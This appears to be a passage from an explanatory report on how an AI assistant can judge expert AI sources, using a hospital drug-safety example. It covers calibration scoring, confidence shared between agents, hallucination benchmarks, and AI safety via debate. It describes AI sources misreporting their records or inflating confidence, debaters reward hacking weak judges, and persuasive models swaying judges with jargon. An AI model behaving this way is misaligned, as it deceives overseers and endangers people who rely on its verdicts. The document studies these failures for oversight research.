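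The matched pair shows how much such answers could weaken the evidence. Suppose the assistant asks the pharmacology model about its record instead of looking it up, and sources with a good record always report it truthfully. If half of the sources with a poor record falsely claim a good one, the claim should raise the assistant's belief from 0.83 to only 0.88, compared with 0.98 for a verified record. If all of them do, the belief should stay at 0.83.

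For this reason, the answers should come from test results, logs and original documents that the source can't edit. Training should also include sources that misreport their records, so that the assistant learns to check their claims against the registry. Before deployment, the developer could train a source system to persuade the finished assistant and see whether the assistant accepts its false claims as often as its true ones.

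These measures work only where independent records exist. If the second drug is new, the pharmacology model may answer every question persuasively and still leave the assistant with no independent way to check the answers. Training needs to include examples like this, in which the right outcome is to refer the case to a pharmacist.

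## Calibration as an alternative

Critical questions are used to find reasons why an expert might be wrong, while calibration is used only to estimate how often the expert is right. A source is calibrated if about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true, about 60% of those it makes with 60% confidence, and so on. A calibrated pharmacology model could report with 90% confidence that a drug combination is safe, and the hospital assistant could compare that number with its threshold for approving the combination.

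Developers can train the source system to express confidence that matches its accuracy, or train the receiving model to rely on each source only as much as that source's reliability justifies.

### The Brier score

Both kinds of training need a score that rewards honest probabilities. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability she actually believes. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score. It averages the squared penalty from the matched-pair example over $N$ claims, where $c_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong:

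$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose the pharmacology model has an 80% chance of being right about a pair of drugs. If it outputs 0.8, its average penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Outputting 1 would raise the average to 0.20, and so would outputting 0.6. Squaring the difference is essential because, with the plain difference as the penalty, the average would be 0.32 for outputting 0.8 and only 0.20 for outputting 1, so the model would learn to express false certainty.

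*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a source that states its overall accuracy as its confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint about which of its claims are wrong. Suppose two pharmacology models are each correct on about 80% of pairs. The first always states 0.8. The second states 0.98 for half of the pairs and 0.62 for the rest, and is right at those rates. Both are calibrated, but an assistant that needs about 95% confidence can act only on the second model's 0.98 answers. The second model also has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.13 against 0.16.

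Researchers often report a separate measure of this ability, called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model whose confidence is always 0.8 scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the other model scores 0.78.

### Training a source to state its confidence

*DualStake* (2026) describes two methods that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Rewarding Doubt has the model state its confidence after answering and rewards it according to a proper scoring rule. RLCR combines a reward based on the Brier score with one for correct answers. Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence.

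Listeners also judge confidence by tone and detail. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, therefore trained models on how a listener would react to their wording. They created the training data in four steps:

1. A speaker model writes ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, expressing its confidence in its own words.
2. A program deletes the answer itself from each response, so that only the phrasing and supporting details remain.
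3. A listener model, told to ignore its own knowledge, estimates how likely it is to accept each response. The researchers count the response as accepted if this probability is above the median.
4. They compare responses to the same question and train the speaker to prefer the better one.

In a ranking that suits a hospital, the best outcomes are that the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst.

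With the simulated listener, training raised AUROC by an average of 20.7 points across three models. In a test with people, listeners accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The trained model hedged more when it was uncertain, and used an authoritative tone or more detail when it was right.

This makes tone informative only in models that have had the training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that ordinary models often add invented details to their answers, such as a claim to remember seeing a film in the cinema. An assistant that had learned to trust an authoritative tone in one source could easily believe details invented by another.

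### Confidence passed between agents

When one agent hands its work to another, it usually passes on an answer and some evidence but doesn't say how likely the answer is to be right. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes training agents to include that probability. The researchers first trained a source agent to answer questions and state its confidence, with a reward based on the Brier score and a further penalty for inaccurate probabilities. They then trained a receiving agent on the source's actual reports, giving extra weight to the words in the receiver's output that depended most on the source's confidence.

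On questions that required several searches, the source answered one part and the receiver continued from there. This pair, trained with confidence scores, was right 59.0% of the time. A similar pair trained without confidence scores was right 47.5% of the time, which was worse than a single trained agent working alone (50.5%).

To check that the receiver was using the number, Fan and colleagues hid it or replaced it with a random one. The table shows the system's accuracy. In the logic and mathematics tests, the source answered the whole question and the receiver reviewed its answer.

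| Confidence the receiver saw | Search questions | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's own | 59.0% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| None | 50.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| A random number | 49.3% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

Losing the number did little harm when the receiver could check the reasoning, but a false number misled it. On the search questions, losing the number lowered the score by nine points. The hospital assistant can't check the drug study, so it would probably benefit from an accurate number but have little protection against a false one.

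Fan and colleagues also argue that an uncalibrated number can be worse than none, citing a test in which accuracy fell sharply when they removed a calibration term from the training. But they removed it from the receiver's training, so the source's numbers were still calibrated. The random numbers are better evidence for the same conclusion.

How the source expresses its confidence matters too. Fan and colleagues calculated confidence from the source's internal scores for two chosen tokens, the units of text a model produces. When the source wrote its confidence in words instead, its AUROC on logic fell from 0.75 to 0.50. A hospital might therefore ask the developer to supply the calculated number in a separate data field.

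These agents had advantages that the hospital's systems would lack. They started from the same base model, and the receiver had practised on reports from the source it would later rely on. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) adds that calibration in a group depends on which agents communicate with which, so a result from one arrangement may not hold in another.

### Why "90% sure" means different things

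An answer can express confidence without a number. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis that gives models 6,000 difficult factual questions and no tools. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because a wrong answer is worse than none, so answering at all is a rough statement of confidence.

Artificial Analysis reports how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, which it calls the hallucination rate. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. In October, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence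 Index* (2026) gave 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The table shows what these rates imply for a listener. The last column leaves out partly correct answers. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its overall score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Questions right | Questions wrong | Share of its answers that are right |
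|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 knew the most of the three models, but its answers were the least likely to be right. An assistant that gave every confident answer the same weight would trust Claude too much or Argon too little. The rate doesn't show why a model answered wrongly, since a wild guess and a sincere error count the same. It also covers only facts recalled from memory.

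Published rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for the same model, so it and OpenAI were almost certainly measuring different things.

The assistant therefore has to adjust each source's stated confidence using that source's record. Suppose two systems both report that they are 90% sure. If one was right in 92% of the cases where it reported this and the other in 70%, the assistant should treat their claims as 92% and 70% likely to be correct.

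### Matching reliance to reliability

A receiving model with good numbers must still decide how to use them. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests this in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, check the partner's work or help it improve. The prompts state every probability, fee and loss, so the researchers could work backwards from the last decision and calculate the choice with the lowest expected cost at each point.

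In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. It has a 70% chance of being good at X. It succeeds at X jobs 90% of the time if it is good at them and 30% of the time if it isn't. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting its ability at X to good or bad with equal probability. A failure on the last job costs 12, and using a backup that never fails costs 3.5.

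If the first job succeeds, the probability that the partner is good at X rises to 0.875. The possibility of an update lowers it to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725. The partner then has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last job, so the expected loss from delegating is 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, slightly less than from using the backup. If the first job fails, the expected loss from delegating is 5.88 and the backup is better. The result on Y makes no difference. Walton's field question also raises a change of version and a record from another kind of task, and this calculation gives each an exact weight.

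GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios, or 96.9%. The table compares it with the other six models. The last two columns come from 74 scenarios in which the model could pay to test a partner before starting work. The test was worth its price in 42 of them.

| Model | Best choices throughout | Bought a needless test (of 32) | Skipped a worthwhile test (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
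| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Some of the errors by DeepSeek and Qwen were responses that the scoring program couldn't read. In a separate test, the models made single decisions after fixed histories. Some models changed their choice when the evidence changed, as they should have, but still chose badly. For example, the best choice was to keep a partner's ordinary contract after the partner passed a quality check, and to pay for a contract with incentives after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet paid for the incentives after a pass and for a still more expensive guarantee after a failure.

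### When a check is worth its price

The expected value of information is the average amount by which a test reduces later costs, before subtracting the price of the test. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The result would reduce later costs by only 0.046 on average, so testing raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Of the seven models, only GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the test.

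A test has no value if no result would change which action is best. This was true of 61 of the 108 needless tests the models bought, even though the results would have made the models' beliefs more accurate.

The hospital assistant can use the same calculation to decide whether to look up the pharmacology model's record. Suppose, as before, that the record for patients with failing kidneys is equally likely to be 98% or 68%, and that approving a dangerous combination does 20 units of harm and withholding a safe one does 1. Without looking, the assistant is 83% sure of a "safe" verdict and should withhold approval, for an average harm of 0.83. If it looks, it approves when the record is 98% (0.02 × 20 = 0.40) and withholds when it is 68% (0.68 × 1 = 0.68), for an average harm of 0.54. The lookup is therefore worth up to 0.29 units. If the two possible records were 90% and 76%, both would be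 below the approval threshold of about 95%, so the assistant would withhold either way and the lookup would be worth nothing.

Models can also learn about a partner from ordinary work. In one route-planning scenario, reserving two advisers' routes costs slightly less at first than relying on one (1.837 against 1.860). But the model then learns only whether at least one route worked, and the total expected cost is higher (9.282 against 8.681). In 15 scenarios with a similar trade-off, Sol always chose the more informative option, Sonnet chose it once, and Haiku never did. Yet Sonnet bought the same information in all seven comparable cases when it was offered as an explicit audit, so a model that checks often may not have learned when checking is useful.

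### Giving models the exact probabilities

The weaker models may have made mistakes because they miscalculated the partner's reliability. Chu and Huang tested this on 24 scenarios by adding the exact probabilities to the prompt and updating them after each observation. Five models then made the best choice at every stage in more scenarios than before. The number stayed the same for Gemini and fell from 24 to 23 for Sol.

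The gains were mostly small. The seven models produced 396 pairs of valid decisions in which the same model saw the same history with and without the probabilities. Adding the probabilities corrected 18 decisions and made 10 others wrong. Qwen seemed to gain the most, going from 12 scenarios to 20, but mostly because it gave readable answers more often. Each model attempted each scenario only once, so some of the changes in both directions could be due to chance.

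Most of these decisions were already right, which left little room for improvement, but the remaining errors show that a model can be told exactly how reliable its partner is and still choose badly. The hospital assistant would have a harder task because no prompt would give it all the probabilities, fees and losses.

### Numbers and questions in the drug case

A calibrated number is easier to use and check than a list of answers. It summarizes the pharmacology model's past reliability in a form that the assistant can compare with a threshold, and the hospital can score it once outcomes are known. Critical questions can reveal that the developer tested the model only on healthy adults, but they don't show whether confidence should fall to 0.9 or 0.6.

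The number can mislead because it averages over cases. A model that is right about 95% of all patients but only 68% of those with failing kidneys could state 95% every time and be perfectly calibrated on the whole group, yet badly overconfident about the doctor's patient. The doctor would have no reason to suspect this from the number alone, but asking the field question would raise the problem directly.

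Calibration can also fail when a system moves to a new setting. A system that always answers "safe, 90% confident" is calibrated in a hospital where 90% of drug pairs are safe. On a ward where only 60% of pairs are safe, the same answer is far too confident.

Sources may also misreport their confidence. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the way a coordinator allocates work can distort the confidence that agents submit, even if their own estimates are meaningful. If the hospital's coordinating agent gave more cases to systems that reported higher confidence, developers would have a reason to inflate the numbers. A single mistake wouldn't show that a reported 98% was inflated, because a well-calibrated source is also wrong 2% of the time at that level. The hospital would need many outcomes to detect the inflation.

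The two approaches fit together because the answers to the questions can determine which number to use. Suppose the message reads "safe, 95% confident". The assistant could proceed as follows:

1. Use the opinion question to confirm that the pharmacology model produced the 95%, and that the coordinating agent didn't add or change it.
2. Use the field question to find the right record: how often this version was right at 95% confidence about patients with failing kidneys.
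3. Replace the stated 95% with the rate in that record and compare it with the threshold for approval.
4. Before any further lookup, consider whether a possible answer would change the decision, and skip the lookup if none would.

For some bad answers, there is no suitable record to calibrate against. If somebody has deleted entries from the drug database, the model's past results come from a system that had the full database. The assistant should then ignore the stated confidence and return to what it believed before the message arrived, unless it can get a verdict based on an intact copy of the database.

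More often, the record exists but is short. If the registry lists only ten comparable verdicts and seven were right, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 35% to 93%. That is too wide for a precise estimate, but even the upper end is below the approval threshold, so the assistant can refer the case to a pharmacist without a better one.

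## Debate as an alternative

Calibrating trust in a source requires a record of its past accuracy, and the hospital may have none for patients like this one. It could instead have a second AI system argue against the pharmacology model's verdict, and let the assistant or a doctor decide which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Debate gives the second system a reason to look for errors in the expert's claim, so the listener does not have to find them alone.

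### How a debate works

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge, who may know far less than either system, decides which one gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training rewards winning.

In the drug case, one debater might answer "safe" and cite the pharmacology model. Its opponent objects that the model's tests covered only healthy adults. The first debater replies that a later test included patients with failing kidneys, and the opponent answers that that test used an older version of the model. The judge now only has to compare two version numbers, which takes no knowledge of pharmacology.

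Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must keep its story consistent with every fact the opponent might mention, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth.

"AI Safety via Debate" supports the proposal with an analogy from the theory of computation. Suppose a debater claims to know the number of primes below a million. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes. The debater must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, so the opponent picks that half and the debater splits it again. After about 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge tests it. With perfect debaters,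 a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Real debates can fall short of this. The opponent may not know enough to find the flaw. The judge may cling to a false belief or be unable to follow even the last step. The evidence may be unavailable. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. In the hospital's case, the hidden evidence might be a trial report that only the drug's manufacturer has. Two debaters could argue about that report at length without giving the judge more reason to believe either of them.

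### Flaws that nobody can find

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong, but neither can say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that a factor exists, but finding it could take too long for any computer, so the opponent can only guess which range to challenge.

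The pharmacology model's defender might present a 100-step argument about how the body absorbs and breaks down the two drugs. If exactly one step is false and the opponent has to guess which, it has a 1% chance of being right. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments with human debaters.

Their solution has the opponent estimate probabilities instead of finding the false claim. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and divides that claim further. This continues until they reach something a person can judge directly. The prover gains points only if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover named, and the points depend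 on the size of the error.

In the 100-step argument, the estimator can say that one step is false, so the conclusion doesn't follow, and that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. If the prover picks a step and shows that it is true, the estimate for that step was off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing.

This protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects some correct ones. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, which means small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose each part has at most an $\epsilon$ probability of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion then has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ probability of coming out differently.

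Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, where two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to fail before the majority was lost, so $\rho$ is 4. With a 1% doubt about each study, the doubt about the majority is at most 4%. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has a $\rho$ of 100, so the same 1% doubts could add up to certainty that it fails. A safety verdict based on many separate trials could therefore survive this kind of debate, while one based on a long chain of chemical reasoning would probably lose even if it was right.

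Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation. The first version of their main theorem contained an error, which they corrected in July 2026. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims it assesses at once, so the prover would have to divide a long argument into a few parts at a time. The theorem is about ideal players and doesn't show that training would produce them.

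### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. The second figure fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one false answer at the start. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any.

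Later experiments used questions about a short story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters were people who could quote the story, and the judge could question them. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes in consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

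*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and let the judges rely on verified quotations from the story. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants, who argued without an opponent, became more persuasive. Persuasive skill helps a judge when an equally skilled opponent can answer, but it is dangerous in a lone adviser. The coordinating agent's message puts the hospital assistant in the position of a judge with a lone adviser.

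*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. But debate clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Much of the benefit in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from the debaters finding the right passage for the judge.

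### Human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose questions on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and had them judge factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

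Judges with mainstream views were more discerning with debate than with consultancy. Debate corrected 43% of their wrong answers and consultancy corrected 42%, but debate led them to abandon only 13% of their right answers, compared with 36% for consultancy. For judges with sceptical views, there was no reliable difference between the two methods. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which would be a very poor record for a real expert, so the experiment exaggerates the danger of listening to a single adviser.

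A later study with a newer debater found a larger gain, though from a lower starting point. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of little-known scientific questions. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. By design, about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. The percentages suggest that about 92 people judged the debates. If so, a 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing.

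Language models gained less reliably as judges in the same study. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance. Weighted voting among several human judges raised accuracy to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges made a significant difference.

### Whether the judge checks

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution. A critic running on the same model could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so it could check the critic's objections itself.

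The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which is the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked something out for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater | Judge | Change in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
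| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the three judges that kept checking. The other two checked less once a critic was present. They summarized the critic's objection and took its word for it. Debate therefore doesn't remove the problem of deference, because a judge can defer to a debater just as it can defer to the pharmacology model.

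The critics in those last two pairs were also no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, so they could offer little help even to a careful judge. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of checking from the effect of a better critic. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

Where the critic helped, it made judges 7 to 10 points less likely to accept a wrong solution and hardly more likely to reject a right one. Nearly all of this improvement came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals changed few verdicts. A hospital might therefore get most of the benefit of a debate from one independent critique.

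### Training debaters to win

Training makes a judge's weaknesses more important, because the debaters can learn to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, while a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions and decided the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers against the correct ones.

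In early tests without a word limit, the critic's objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a real flaw.

In a hospital, a critic that wins by overwhelming the judge would produce blanket distrust. Letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did, removes some of the pressure to invent objections, but a critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the verdict still has a reason to attack a good one.

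### Debaters who sound like experts

An opponent has a reason to raise Walton's critical questions against an appeal to expertise, so the judge doesn't have to think of them. But the judge still has to weigh the answers, and a debater can make a bad answer sound authoritative.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add specialist jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim that could anchor the reader's judgment. The rewritten side was right in some debates and wrong in others. Overall, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side. Jargon alone moved them by 7.2 points, but too few people read those debates to rule out chance.

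Only 30% of readers correctly identified the manipulated side, even with an opponent arguing against it. Those readers chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one language model, so ordinary jargon may have less effect.

Language models have similar weaknesses. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, found that small open-weight judges often accepted forceful false answers with high confidence. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that when models discuss a verdict, those that take a dominant tone or appeal to authority can lead the others towards a bad conclusion. None of these experiments gave one debater an expert title while keeping its arguments the same. Outside debate, expert labels strongly swayed the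 models that Bajaj and Tiganj tested, so an expert title might well sway a model judging a debate.

A debater's confidence is also a poor guide. When a model debates a copy of itself, each side should expect to win half the time, but *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that both sides are overconfident.

### Debate over the safety verdict

How much a debate adds in the drug case depends mainly on what the opponent knows. Suppose the pharmacology model's verdict has raised the probability that the drugs are safe together to 0.82, or odds of 4.5 to 1. Suppose also that, among pairs the pharmacology model calls safe, an opponent finds a serious objection to 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. If the opponent finds no such objection here, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, to about 20 to 1, which is just enough to approve the combination.

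Now suppose the opponent can search only the same incomplete drug database. If it objects to 10% of dangerous pairs and 10% of safe ones, a lack of objection multiplies the odds that a pair is safe by 0.9/0.9 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues, both sides used the same model. That makes them equally skilled, but it probably also gives them many of the same blind spots. A hospital would do better with an opponent that has different training or access to different records.

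The assistant can ask critical questions without an opponent, and looking up a version number or a test result takes very little effort. But it has to know enough to ask about kidney failure, and it has to judge the answers honestly when nobody is there to object. An opponent could supply missing knowledge and challenge a careless judgment.

Debate takes time. Carro and colleagues' debates had six speeches of up to 100 words each, and each session in Rahman and colleagues' study took a person about 11 minutes. That would be reasonable for a dangerous and disputed combination, but not for every routine question a doctor asks. The assistant could start with the questions it can answer from records, and bring in an opponent only if the decision is still open and an objection could change it.

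Neither method helps if the relevant evidence doesn't exist. If nobody has studied the two drugs in patients with failing kidneys, the right conclusion is that the answer is unknown. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, provided it can show that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could avoid defeat on any question by saying that it was too hard.

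### Debates with required questions

A hospital could combine the two methods by requiring the debater who cites an expert to answer Walton's questions. If the burden of proof were divided as in Carneades, the debater defending the safety verdict would have to show that the pharmacology model's tests covered the right field and that its verdict rests on evidence, while an opponent who alleged bias would have to produce some sign of it. This would keep the defender from relying on the expert's title alone and the opponent from winning just by raising doubts.

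Some debates already use such rules. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, unanswered arguments count as conceded and the judge must ignore style. The prompts in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) tell debaters that the judge will favour decisive tests, verified quotations and accurate statements of confidence. Liu and colleagues propose checklists for judges too, but haven't tested them. These rules would do little to improve a judge that only summarizes the debate, so the hospital should also require the judge to open the registry or the trial report before deciding.

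Debate can also include calibration. When an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes training agents to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence that other agents state. Its agents discuss a question instead of arguing before a judge. Results from such discussions need careful interpretation, because *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) cites an analysis that attributed most of their gains to voting rather than discussion.

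### ARGORA

A formula could also decide which arguments prevail. In *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), several language models propose answers and argue for and against them. An orchestrator model arranges the arguments in a tree, where each supports or attacks the one above it, and gives each a base score between 0 and 1. A fixed rule then calculates each argument's final strength, working from the bottom of the tree upwards.

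ARGORA can use different rules to calculate an argument's strength. Under one common rule, an argument with base score $w$ has a strength of $w + (1-w)s$ if it has a single supporter of strength $s$, and $w(1-s)$ if it has a single attacker of strength $s$.

Suppose the claim that the drugs are safe together has a base score of 0.5, and the pharmacology model's verdict, which supports the claim, has a base score of 0.8. The claim's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. An opponent objects that nobody has tested this version of the model on patients with failing kidneys, and the orchestrator scores the objection at 0.9. The verdict's strength falls to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the claim's strength falls to 0.54. An undercutter should work this way, returning the claim almost to its base score. A report that patients had fallen ill on the combination would attack the claim directly and could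 push its strength well below 0.5.

ARGORA also uses the tree to find which argument decided the outcome, removing one link at a time and recalculating. Without the kidney objection, the claim would return to 0.90, so the objection's effect is 0.54 − 0.90 = −0.36. A pharmacist could see from this that the decision depends on whether that objection is correct.

The calculation is only as reliable as its base scores, which a language model supplies. If the word "specialist" led the orchestrator to score the kidney objection at only 0.2, the claim would keep a strength of 0.82. That deference would be harder to notice in a score than in a sentence. As a second check, a judge in ARGORA reads a summary of the discussion without seeing the scores and can overrule the tree. But the judge is also the orchestrator, so it may repeat its mistake.

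ARGORA also discards arguments worded too similarly to ones already in the tree. This keeps paraphrases from accumulating, but it could also discard a separate trial that found the same result as an earlier one, or count a single trial twice if two reports describe it in different words.

Jin and colleagues report that when the models initially disagreed, ARGORA moved them to the right answer more often than it introduced new errors. A safer version for the hospital would take some base scores from outside the models. The registry's test results could set the score for the pharmacology model's verdict, and the kidney objection could get full strength if the registry has no test on such patients. The models would still propose the arguments but would no longer set the weight given to a specialist's verdict.
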